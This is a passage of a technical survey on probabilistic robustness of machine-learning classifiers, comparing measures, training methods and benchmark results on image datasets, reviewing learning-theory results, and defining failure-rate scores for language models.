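The oldest general bound on Wasserstein risk uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the loss never changes by more than K times the distance moved. The risk at any order is at most R_clean + Kε. For deep networks, the known values of K are often too large for this bound to be useful. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite upper bounds of around a million for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. With K = 10⁶, even a radius of ε = 0.001 adds 1,000 to the bound. The 0-1 loss has no finite K because it jumps at the decision boundary.

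Chu replaces the constant with a growth function. Let Δ_i(t) be the largest increase in loss that a move of length at most t can cause at input i. The adversary can always move a fraction (ε/t)ʳ of each input a distance t, which uses exactly the allowed budget. This gives a lower bound for equally weighted inputs:

$$R_r(\varepsilon)-R_{\text{clean}}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sup_{t\ge\varepsilon}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\Big)^r\Delta_i(t)$$

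For the upper bound, Chu takes the largest growth function over all inputs, writes it as a function of tʳ, and finds the smallest concave function above it. The increase in risk is at most the value of this concave function at εʳ. The loss does not have to be smooth, convex or Lipschitz.

In the three-point example at order 1, the lower bound is (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 20%. The largest growth function jumps to 1 at a distance of 0.1, so the concave function above it is t/0.1 up to that distance, which gives an upper bound of 50% at ε = 0.05. The true value is 35%. The lower bound is too low because it gives every point the same budget, and the upper bound is too high because it treats all three points as being as vulnerable as the first. At order 2 the upper bound is 25%, which is exact because the adversary's budget is too small to move all of the first point.

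The growth function also shows when Wasserstein risk is infinite and therefore useless. If the loss grows with the square of the distance and the input space is unbounded, an order-1 adversary can move a share ε/t of the probability a distance t. This raises the mean loss by roughly (ε/t) × t² = εt, which grows without limit as t increases. Chu proves that at any finite order, the two bounds are either finite at every radius or infinite at every radius. Images don't have this problem because their color values have a fixed range.

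Computing the growth functions exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so Chu bounds them layer by layer with an "adversarial score". He gives each layer a concave function that limits how much its output can change when its input moves by t, then chains these functions. The score is tighter than the Lipschitz bound when a layer's output levels off. For example, a sigmoid unit has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25. For t = 10 the Lipschitz bound is 2.5, but the score is 0.99 because a sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1. For t = 1 the two are almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.245.

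For linear layers, ReLU activations and the cross-entropy loss, the score equals the Lipschitz bound. The layer-by-layer method therefore doesn't improve on that bound for plain ReLU classifiers, which are still common in robustness tests. For attention layers, the score assumes a known limit on the size of the layer's input.

Chu tested the certificate on a network with two inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, which predicts travel times to the center of Madrid. For radii up to 0.001, the score was tighter than the Lipschitz bound. The gradient approximation was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so it could not serve as a guarantee. His MNIST experiments measured the gap between training and test accuracy, not the certificate, so they do not show whether the bound is tight enough to be useful for an image classifier.

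## Do the measures rank trained classifiers differently?

The choice of measure can change which trained network a developer would pick. Under Rice and colleagues' q-norms, an ordinary and an adversarially trained network swapped ranks as q grew. For the failure probability, two comparisons of training methods reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they counted different images. In 2022, Robey and colleagues found that a network trained on CVaR was probabilistically robust on more images than any adversarially trained one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found in PRBench that adversarial training gives higher probabilistic robustness.

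### The 2022 experiments

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten methods, seven of which are in this table. They tested the networks at radius 8/255, using 100 uniform perturbations per image to compute ProbAcc. DALE is an earlier form of adversarial training by some of the same researchers.

| Training | Clean | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) | ProbAcc(0.01) | PGD attack |
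|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 84.42% | 82.11% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 79.50% | 77.96% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 84.38% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Adversarial, DALE | 84.83% | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% | 50.02% |

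The CVaR network has the highest ProbAcc at every tolerance but the lowest accuracy under attack. The ProbAcc ranking also changes with the tolerance, as the ordinary network is ahead of both adversarially trained networks at ρ = 0.1 and 0.05 but behind them at ρ = 0.01. Training on a measure between the average and the worst case does not guarantee a good ProbAcc, since the tilted-loss and q-norm networks do worse than the ordinary one at all three tolerances.

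At ρ = 0.01, the lead is 6.23 points over the PGD-trained network but 5.65 over DALE, the best baseline, although the paper claims more than six points over all baselines. As ρ decreases, the lead over the ordinary network grows from 5.1 to 9.4 points, as the paper states for the baselines in general, but the lead over the PGD-trained network shrinks from 8.3 to 6.2.

The CVaR network's lead is smaller on the other two datasets. On SVHN, its ProbAcc(0.01) is 91.74%, compared with 89.92% for noise training. On MNIST, it scores 98.54% and the PGD-trained network scores 98.34%, but the PGD-trained network keeps 94.45% accuracy under attack, compared with 26.03% for the CVaR network. A developer who chose adversarial training on MNIST would therefore give up very little ProbAcc.

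### PRBench

Zhang and colleagues trained their 229 models on seven datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet, using ten architectures and 13 training methods. They measured clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, mean PR at four radii, ProbAcc at three tolerances, training time, and the gap between training and test scores.

Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with training at radius 8/255, seem to reverse the 2022 results. The PGD-trained network has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 98.01%, compared with 92.56% for the CVaR network. All six forms of adversarial training in their main comparison score above 97.8%, and no network trained on random perturbations reaches 95%.

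The reason is that Zhang and colleagues compute ProbAcc and mean PR only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so each network has its own set of test images. Multiplying by clean accuracy corrects for this, as it did for the noise scores earlier. The product, in the third column of figures below, is the share of all images that the network classifies correctly without noise and keeps within the tolerance.

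| Training | Clean | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 44.77% |
| Adversarial, ALP | 73.98% | 97.85% | 72.4% | 48.41% |

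With all images counted, noise training ranks first and PGD training falls below ordinary training. Changing the denominator moves ALP, a variant that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, from three points ahead of noise training in the second column to 17 points behind in the third.

The product is one minus the repaired risk of Bungert and colleagues. Under the 2022 score, images also pass if the network mislabels them when clean but labels them correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. There are probably few such images.

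The reverse conversion divides the 2022 ProbAcc(0.01) scores by clean accuracy. This gives about 84% for ordinary training, 94% for CVaR and 98% for PGD, the same order as in PRBench. In both sets of experiments, CVaR therefore ranks above PGD when the score is a share of all test inputs, but below it when the score is a share of correctly classified inputs.

### Is it a mistake to count misclassified images?

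Zhang and colleagues describe the 2022 practice as a potential evaluation inconsistency, which they found in the code and corrected. They argue that a network that mislabels a clean image and keeps the wrong label under noise is only "robustly wrong".

Robey and colleagues define ProbAcc by agreement with the true label, so an image that the network keeps mislabeling under perturbation counts as a failure. Their numbers fit this definition. The PGD-trained network mislabels 15.6% of clean images and has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 82.32%. If most of the mislabeled images had counted as robust, its ProbAcc(0.01) would be well above 90%.

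Zhang and colleagues support their correction by quoting a rule from *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024) that the robustness of a wrongly classified sample "should be 0". But an image that scores zero still counts in the average, so the rule supports the 2022 denominator better than the PRBench one.

PRBench also uses different sets of images for different measures. It computes adversarial accuracy on all test images, but PR only on correctly classified ones. The PGD-trained network's mean PR of 99.63% is therefore not directly comparable with its 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be about 55% on correctly classified images alone.

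### What each denominator is good for

Counting only the images a network classifies correctly shows how likely noise is to make a correct answer wrong. An engineer who knows the clean error rate needs this number to work out how many errors a noisier sensor would add. It also suits systems in which someone has already checked the clean answer.

A robustness score computed only on the images a network classifies correctly is a poor way to choose between networks, because each network is scored on a different set of images. Suppose network A classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and stays within the tolerance on 90 of those 95. Network B classifies only the 84 easiest images correctly and stays within the tolerance on 82 of those. A passes the same 82 images and eight more, but it scores 95% (90/95) while B scores 98% (82/84).

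Testing only correctly classified images also gives a constant network a perfect score again, a result Wang, Webb and Rainforth had avoided by using the true label. On CIFAR-10, a network that always answers "cat" scores 100% on the images it classifies correctly, but 10% on all images.

A score used to choose between networks that will face the same inputs should count all images, because an error matters just as much if the network also misclassifies the image without noise. But this score mixes two kinds of error, so a network can raise it by becoming more accurate on clean images without becoming less sensitive to noise. Both papers also report clean accuracy, which lets a reader convert either score into the other.

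PRBench also computes a composite score by rescaling seven metrics to a common range and adding them. With equal weights, adversarial training scores highest. But clean accuracy then has only a seventh of the weight, while mean PR and ProbAcc, which exclude misclassified images, together have two sevenths.

A third option is to test two networks only on the images that both classify correctly, but the published averages don't determine this score. The noise-trained network fails the ProbAcc(0.01) test on about 10.6% of all images, and any share of these could be among the 83.83% that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly. The noise-trained network could therefore score anywhere from 87% to 100% on that subset, compared with 98% for the PGD-trained network, so these figures don't show that adversarial training makes classification of the *same* images more robust to noise of this size.

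### What the denominator does not explain

The two studies' results for PGD training are nearly identical when all images are included (82.3% and 82.2%), but their results for the other methods differ. Noise training had no effect on ProbAcc(0.01) in the 2022 study but raised it by four points in PRBench. CVaR training raised it by nine points in the 2022 study but lowered it by two in PRBench.

The two CVaR networks are clearly different. The PRBench one has a clean accuracy of 89.91% instead of 93.82%, and it keeps 41.79% accuracy under ten steps of PGD instead of 0.71%. (The resistance is not real: its accuracy falls to 33.45% after twenty steps and to zero under AutoAttack.)

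A different training tolerance might be the cause. Robey and colleagues report that lowering ρ in training reduces clean accuracy and improves accuracy under PGD, though Bungert and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind on CIFAR-10. For their main tables, Robey and colleagues chose the training tolerance from eight values between 0.01 and 4 and were surprised to find that larger values tended to give a better ProbAcc. The PRBench settings list 20 perturbations per image for CVaR training but no tolerance.

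Values of 1 or more are odd, because the "tail" then includes every perturbation. If the selected value was 1 or more, the winning CVaR network of 2022 was in effect trained on the average loss over 20 random perturbations per image. Its success would then be evidence for noise training with many samples per image rather than for CVaR. That would also be more consistent with PRBench, where simple noise training beats CVaR and takes about a twentieth of the time per epoch (3 seconds against 61).

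### Larger noise

All the scores so far are for noise about as large as in training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks at larger radii and found that the scores of noise-trained networks drop sharply while those of adversarially trained ones hardly change. This is still true when all images count. The table gives mean PR under uniform noise multiplied by clean accuracy:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
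|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At radius 0.03, the PGD-trained network is nearly ten points behind the one trained on uniform noise. It overtakes the noise-trained network between 0.08 and 0.10, and is 13 points ahead at 0.12. The denominator cannot explain this lead. The noise-trained network is right under noise on 66.4% of all images, or at most 72.2% if noise corrected every image that it mislabels when clean. Even if all of these were among the images that the PGD-trained network gets right, the noise-trained network would score at most 86% on that set, compared with 94.85% for the PGD-trained network.

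The radius at which noise training and PGD training change order depends on the noise used in training. The network trained on Gaussian noise stays level with PGD training up to a radius of 0.12. Its training noise was probably larger than the uniform noise at the same nominal radius. A developer who expects stronger noise can train the network on it.

The ranking also depends on architecture. For all five pretrained vision transformers in PRBench, noise training beats PGD training by about 9 to 15 points in ProbAcc(0.01) when all images are counted. ViT-Base, for example, scores 94.8% with noise training and 86.0% with PGD training. At radius 0.12, four of the five transformers still have higher noise accuracy with noise training. For the fifth and smallest, DeiT-Tiny, the two methods are almost equal (74.6% with noise training and 75.0% with PGD training).

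### Is separate training for probabilistic robustness needed?

Based on their results, Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness, because strong adversarial training already provides it. They don't consider such methods obsolete. They say the observation holds under their current evaluation setting, and they want others to test it.

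The paper's claim that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training is too strong. PGD training lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 11 points, and at the training radius it leaves fewer images robust to noise than ordinary training does. The abstract mentions the lost accuracy, but the robustness scores don't reflect it because of their denominator.

KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues built as a diagnostic, is better evidence for the hypothesis. It searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities most, then trains on it with the usual cross-entropy loss. Compared with uniform-noise training, it scores 3.5 points lower on ProbAcc(0.01) over all images but almost 45 points higher under AutoAttack. The two methods are level at radius 0.08, and KL-PGD is ahead at larger radii. That seems a good trade for a system that might face both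 noise and attackers.

*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) observes that existing adversarial training targets only the worst case. Its method, AT-PR, looks for adversarial examples surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. Among PRBench's ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, AT-PR has the highest ProbAcc(0.01) on correctly classified images, at 98.24%, but this is only 0.1 points more than KL-PGD. Over all images, AT-PR scores lower than KL-PGD (84.8% against 85.9%), and it takes 160 seconds per epoch instead of 27.

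If a system faces only noise no larger than in training, neither kind of specialized method looks necessary. In PRBench, adding uniform noise to the training images takes no longer than ordinary training and gives the best result over all images. The main reason to doubt this is that the same training method achieved nothing in the 2022 experiments.

### The 2026 results

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), from September 2026, tests another method for probabilistic robustness, at noise scales from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows some of its results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks' scores under noise are far above their clean accuracy, so these scores presumably cover only correctly classified images. The last two columns show the scores multiplied by clean accuracy.

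| Training | Clean | PGD attack | PR at 0.1 | PR at 0.2 | All images, 0.1 | All images, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial, CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 95.37% | 78.77% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

PAT has the highest PR at every noise scale, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with both architectures tested, but it scores 13 points lower under the PGD attack than PGD training does. Average and worst-case measures can therefore rank two networks differently even when both were trained on adversarial examples.

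At a scale of 0.1, PAT leads CLP, a relative of ALP, by only 0.16 points in PR, and another training run could easily reverse that. Counting all images puts CLP first at 0.1 in all four combinations of dataset and architecture, and PAT first at 0.2 in all four. PAT's gain at 0.2 is larger and looks more reliable. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, PAT classifies 33.5% of all images correctly under noise, compared with 30.2% for CLP and 29.2% for PGD training.

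The comparison leaves out noise-trained networks, although the paper mentions that training on random perturbations improves PR. In PRBench, training on stronger noise did about as well as PGD training up to radius 0.12, so a network trained on noise at a scale of 0.2 would have been the obvious one to compare with PAT.

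## Is a probabilistic robustness target easier to learn than a worst-case one?

Any of these measures can also serve as a training target, and the number of examples a learner needs depends on the target. Tolerating a small share of failures makes learning easier for some artificial classes of classifiers, but not in general. Learning is reliably easier with a loss that rises gradually with the failure probability p(x) instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at the tolerance ρ.

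### Sample complexity, VC dimension and proper learning

A learner receives n labeled examples and a class of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs to return, with high probability, a classifier whose risk is within η of the lowest in the class. A proper learner must return a member of the class. The usual proper learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns the member with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Training a neural network approximates ERM.

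The VC dimension measures how rich a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs on which its classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. For example, the classifiers on a line that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. For ordinary classification error, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

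As Raman and colleagues recount, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that there are classes that no proper learner can learn under adversarial error, even if they have finite VC dimension and the learner gets unlimited examples. Improper learners, which may return a classifier from outside the class, can still learn them.

### A class that a tolerance makes easy

Robey and colleagues argue that a tolerance avoids this difficulty. Their Proposition 4.2 states that for any constant ρ₀ between 0 and ½, there is a class with the following sample complexity, up to constant factors:

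$$n\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\log_2(1/\rho_0)\,/\,\eta^2 & \text{if }\rho=0\\[2pt] 1/\eta^2 & \text{if }\rho_0\le\rho\le 1-\rho_0\end{cases}$$

The construction starts with m inputs whose neighborhoods do not overlap, where m is slightly larger than log₂(1/ρ₀). The class contains one classifier for each of the 2^m subsets of these inputs. Each classifier outputs 0 in a tiny region near each input in its subset and 1 everywhere else. Each region has probability at most ρ₀/m, and no two classifiers share a region.

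On unperturbed inputs, this class has VC dimension 1. At ρ = 0, even the smallest region counts as a failure, so the classifiers produce all 2^m patterns of passing and failing on the m inputs. The VC dimension that matters for learning is then m, which is 8 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 31 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁹. The saving grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀ by Robey and colleagues' own formula, although they call it exponential.

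At a tolerance of ρ₀ or more, the target is easier to learn because every classifier in the class has the same risk. The regions are then too small to affect the outcome, so every classifier passes on all inputs with label 1 and fails on all inputs with label 0. The learner could pick one without seeing any data, and the remaining 1/η² examples serve only to estimate this shared risk.

Under the proposition, such classes exist, but the class is different for each ρ₀. This does not imply that a tolerance reduces the sample complexity for neural networks or any other class used in practice. The paper's list of contributions omits this restriction and includes the broader claim that the sample complexity "is the same as ERM", which Bungert and colleagues repeat.

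### Classes that a tolerance does not help

Raman and colleagues, by contrast, prove that for every tolerance ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the loss that equals 1 when p(x) > ρ. The perturbations are ordinary uniform noise in a norm ball.

They also start from the 2019 construction, but add a block of probability exactly ρ to each neighborhood. All classifiers answer 0 in this block, which is wrong for an input with label 1. Each classifier therefore already errs with the maximum allowed probability at every chosen input, and any additional region of error, however small, makes it fail. The classifiers again produce every pattern of passing and failing.

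To turn this into an impossibility proof, Raman and colleagues take 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The data come from 2m of these inputs, all with label 1. For any choice of the 2m inputs, one classifier in the class passes on all of them. But m examples cover at most half of the 2m inputs and don't determine the rest, and the learner must still return a classifier from the class, which fails on m of the 3m inputs. For at least one choice of the 2m inputs, the returned classifier's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class for which no number of examples is enough.

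An improper learner could solve this problem with the classifier that always outputs 1, which is correct throughout all the neighborhoods but is not in the hypothesis class.

The construction depends on matching the tolerance exactly. With ρ = 0.01 and ten chosen inputs, each additional region has probability below 0.001. At a tolerance of 0.011, every classifier would pass on all ten inputs, and at 0.009 every classifier would fail on all of them. A real network's failure probabilities are unlikely to be arranged like this, so the theorem is better read as a limit on what one can prove from VC dimension alone than as a prediction that training will fail.

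The theorem also requires infinitely many perturbations. If there are only K, a class with VC dimension V is properly learnable at any tolerance with about V ln K/η² examples. The proof replaces each of the n training inputs with its K perturbed versions. A class with VC dimension V can label these nK points in at most about (nK)^V ways, which is too few to produce all 2ⁿ patterns of passing and failing once n is well above V ln K.

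For CIFAR-10 images stored as files, K is at most 17³⁰⁷² at radius 8/255, so ln K is at most about 8,700. Proper learning is therefore possible in principle, though the bound is far too large to be useful for a network. The bound is the same at ρ = 0, so it shows no advantage for a positive tolerance.

### Losses without a jump

Raman and colleagues also identify losses for which a finite VC dimension is enough. They write them in terms of a margin that equals 1 − 2p(x) in the two-class case, so each loss is a function of the failure probability p:

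| Loss | Value at failure probability p | Steepest slope | Finite VC dimension sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | p | 1 | yes |
| Hinge | 2p | 2 | yes |
| Squared | 4p² | 8 | yes |
| Exponential | e^(2p − 1) | 5.4 | yes |
| CVaR of the 0-1 loss | min(p/ρ, 1) | 1/ρ | yes |
| Quantile of the 0-1 loss | 1 if p > ρ, otherwise 0 | jump at ρ | no |
| Essential supremum | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | jump at 0 | no |

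The deciding property is Lipschitz continuity, which means that the slope has a finite limit L. ERM then needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{V L^2\ln(L/\eta)+\ln(1/\beta)}{\eta^2},$$

where β is the allowed probability of missing the margin η.

The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit randomly assigned labels. A loss with slope at most L increases this complexity by at most a factor of L, so it is enough to bound the complexity of the classifiers' outputs averaged over perturbations. One classifier chosen to fit the labels on average can't fit them better than a separate classifier chosen for each perturbation, so this complexity is at most the mean complexity under a single random perturbation. With one perturbation per input, the problem is ordinary classification of slightly altered inputs, and the VC dimension limits its complexity regardless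 of the perturbation set's size or shape.

Most of these losses are not really compromises between the average and the worst case. The hinge loss is twice the average, and the squared loss gives an input with p = 0.01 a penalty of 0.0004. Only CVaR approaches the worst case, and its guarantee weakens as ρ falls. At ρ = 0.01 its slope is 100, so the bound requires at least 10,000 times as many examples as for the average loss. This is an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and learning may need far fewer.

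The q-norm of the 0-1 loss, p^(1/q), rises infinitely steeply at p = 0, so the theorem does not cover it directly. But the curve is continuous, so a curve with limited slope can approximate it. For q = 10, replacing the curve with a constant 0.1 wherever p is below 10⁻¹⁰ changes no value by more than 0.1 and limits the slope to 10⁸. The same method works for any margin of error, so finite VC dimension is sufficient here too, but the bound is extremely large.

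A limited slope is sufficient but not necessary for learning. Raman and colleagues give the ordinary 0-1 loss as a counterexample, since it ignores perturbations and is learnable. Even a finite VC dimension is not always necessary. In their example, the classifiers oscillate rapidly and the noise multiplies each input by a random number between −1 and 1. Nearly every classifier then fails on half of the perturbations of nearly every input, so again the classifiers perform almost equally well.

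### Training against a stricter standard

The jump is also no obstacle if the learner trains at a stricter tolerance ρ* than the tolerance ρ used in testing. Raman and colleagues prove that ERM at ρ* then gives a risk at ρ within η of the lowest risk in the class at ρ*. Their proof uses a ramp, which the learner never has to compute, that rises from 0 at p = ρ* to 1 at p = ρ. The ramp lies between the two step-shaped losses and has a finite slope, so the earlier argument applies to it.

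The number of examples needed grows with 1/(ρ − ρ*)², where ρ is the test tolerance and ρ* is the stricter tolerance used in training. For ρ = 0.05, this factor is 625 if ρ* = 0.01 and 10,000 if ρ* = 0.04. However, the guarantee is only as good as the best classifier at the stricter tolerance, whose risk may be high.

With ρ* = 0, the learner minimizes the worst-case loss on its training examples. The resulting model is probabilistically robust under any fixed sampling distribution μ, even if the learner does not know μ. This gives some theoretical support to the PRBench finding that adversarial training also produces robustness to noise. But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the true minimum of the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training relies on attacks that may miss the worst perturbation.

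Worst-case learning benefits from similar slack. Proper learning becomes possible if the learner trains on a larger perturbation set than the one used in testing and every error in the smaller set belongs to a small ball of errors in the larger one. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the set, which grows with the number of input dimensions. The bound for a positive tolerance has no such term, which is a theoretical advantage for high-dimensional inputs.

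### Does a best classifier exist?

These results compare a learner's risk with the lowest risk in a class, but there may be no classifier that reaches that lowest risk. For two labels and the class of all measurable classifiers, Bungert and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier exists whenever Ψ, the function that turns the failure probability into a loss, is concave and non-decreasing. CVaR meets this condition. Whether an optimal classifier exists for the quantile's step function, which doesn't meet it, remains open.

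An example shows where the usual proof fails. Suppose two data points with different labels have neighborhoods that share 10% of their volume, and ρ = 0.09. A classifier can divide the shared region into thin stripes of alternating labels, so that each point is misclassified on about 5% of its perturbations, which is below ρ. Finer stripes work equally well, but in the limit every location in the region has an even mixture of both labels, which is not a classifier. Assigning the whole region to one label produces a classifier, but the point with the other label is then misclassified on 10% of its perturbations, which exceeds ρ.

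With CVaR, this last step does not increase the loss. The mixture gives each point a loss of 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56, while assigning the region to one label gives losses of 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Bungert and colleagues prove more generally that if Ψ is concave, thresholding an optimal mixture at almost any level to get a classifier does not raise the risk.

Concavity guarantees that an optimum exists for both the original risk and their repaired version, which always counts a misclassified clean input as an error. For the quantile's step function, they prove existence only for soft classifiers, which output a number between 0 and 1. These include neural networks with continuous activations and bounded weights. For such networks, whether training can find an optimum is therefore a greater concern than whether one exists.

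### How high can robust accuracy go?

Even the best classifier makes errors if the same image could belong to two classes. The lowest achievable error rate is called the Bayes error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images.

Robustness lowers the limit further, because a classifier must also give the same answer throughout each neighborhood, and neighborhoods from different classes can overlap. A companion paper, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), estimates that no classifier could exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best certified training methods improved from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The limit is an estimate because nobody knows the true distribution of images and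 labels.

Zhang and Sun use the same criterion for probabilistic robustness as the repaired measure. They prove that the highest achievable accuracy is above the worst-case limit and rises with the tolerance ρ. It cannot fall as ρ increases, because every classifier passes on at least as many inputs when the tolerance is higher.

They also show that an optimal classifier gives each input the most common label among its neighbors, and conclude that voting over the neighborhood always helps. The argument is simple when the tolerance is below one half. If the label at x is not the most common one nearby, at least half of the neighbors disagree with it, so x already fails and changing its label does no harm.

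This reasoning holds the neighbors' labels fixed. If the vote relabels them too, it can reduce robustness. Suppose a classifier is right throughout the ball around a CIFAR-10 image and gives a different label everywhere outside it. Nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its edge, where most of a point's own neighbors lie outside the ball, so after the vote nearly all perturbations of the image have the wrong label.

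The spherical cap from the flat-boundary calculation shows how much a tolerance raises the limit. Suppose two inputs with different labels both pass at tolerance ρ under uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball. Every point in the overlap of their balls has the wrong label for one of them, so the overlap can fill at most a fraction 2ρ of each ball. The overlap consists of two equal caps, so the inputs must be at least 2v_ρ apart, where v_ρ is the distance from the ball's center at which a cap contains a fraction ρ of the volume. This holds whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary.

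In 3,072 dimensions, the required separation between classes is 0.084ε at ρ = 0.01, compared with 2ε in the worst case. For example, if inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 along one direction, the true label changes at 0.5, and ε is 0.05, then worst-case accuracy can be at most 90%, but the limit at ρ = 0.01 is about 99.6%. Overlap between classes therefore limits probabilistic robustness for images much less than it limits worst-case robustness.

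## How is probabilistic robustness defined for language models?

The measures so far apply to classifiers that give each input one label. A language model takes a text prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get an acceptable response on one try and a harmful one on the next, so a prompt has a failure probability even without perturbation.

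A definition of robustness needs two distributions, one over prompts and one over responses. It also needs a judge, meaning a person, program or rule that decides which responses count as failures.

### Distributions over prompts

Text changes in whole tokens, unlike an image, where every pixel can change slightly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, replacing one token of a 100-token prompt gives about ten million new prompts. Most would make no sense, even if sampled uniformly. The number of changed tokens is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning. Testers therefore build the sampling distribution μ from specific kinds of change, such as typos, paraphrases, reordered options or different prompt templates.

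*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses two such distributions. Format perturbations change labels and separators, so "Option 1:" might become "Option i):". Text perturbations add typos, invisible characters and markup.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions as graphs. To test a model in conversation, for example, a tester can make each node a question and connect questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph then supplies the questions for one conversation.

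Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate each prompt from 200 random numbers. A fixed map turns the numbers into 40 points in the token embedding space of a small "surrogate" language model, and each point becomes the nearest token. The text does not resemble what a user would type, but anyone with the same map can sample from the same distribution.

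Their results depend heavily on that map. They count a failure when a response reaches 20,000 tokens, a sign that the model does not stop when it should. With one surrogate, the estimated failure probability ranges from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which failed on all 200 prompts. Changing the surrogate raises the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 0.93% to 54.5%. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the failure.

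### Failure rates within and across prompts

Let D be the distribution over prompts. It can contain variations of a single prompt or the requests of all users. For a prompt x, let o be a response drawn from the model M, and let J(x, o) = 1 if the judge calls it a failure. The failure rate of the prompt is

$$r(x)=\mathbb{P}_{o\sim M(x)}\big[J(x,o)=1\big].$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Two scores for the whole model follow from it:

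$$\text{overall failure rate}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[r(x)\big],\qquad F(\rho)=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big[r(x)>\rho\big].$$

The first corresponds to one minus mean PR. The second, the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds ρ, corresponds to one minus ProbAcc(ρ).

The counterpart of model A from the earlier comparison is a language model that fails in 1% of its responses to every prompt. The counterpart of model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

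| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts with a failure rate above 0.5% | 100% | 1% |
| Prompts with a failure rate above 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 100 responses | 63% | 1% |
| Failure rate under greedy decoding | usually 0% | 1% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so a prompt gets the same response every time. Each prompt's failure rate is then either 0 or 1, and the two scores are equal at any ρ below 1. Model B still fails on 1% of prompts, but Model A usually stops failing altogether because the most likely continuation is usually harmless.

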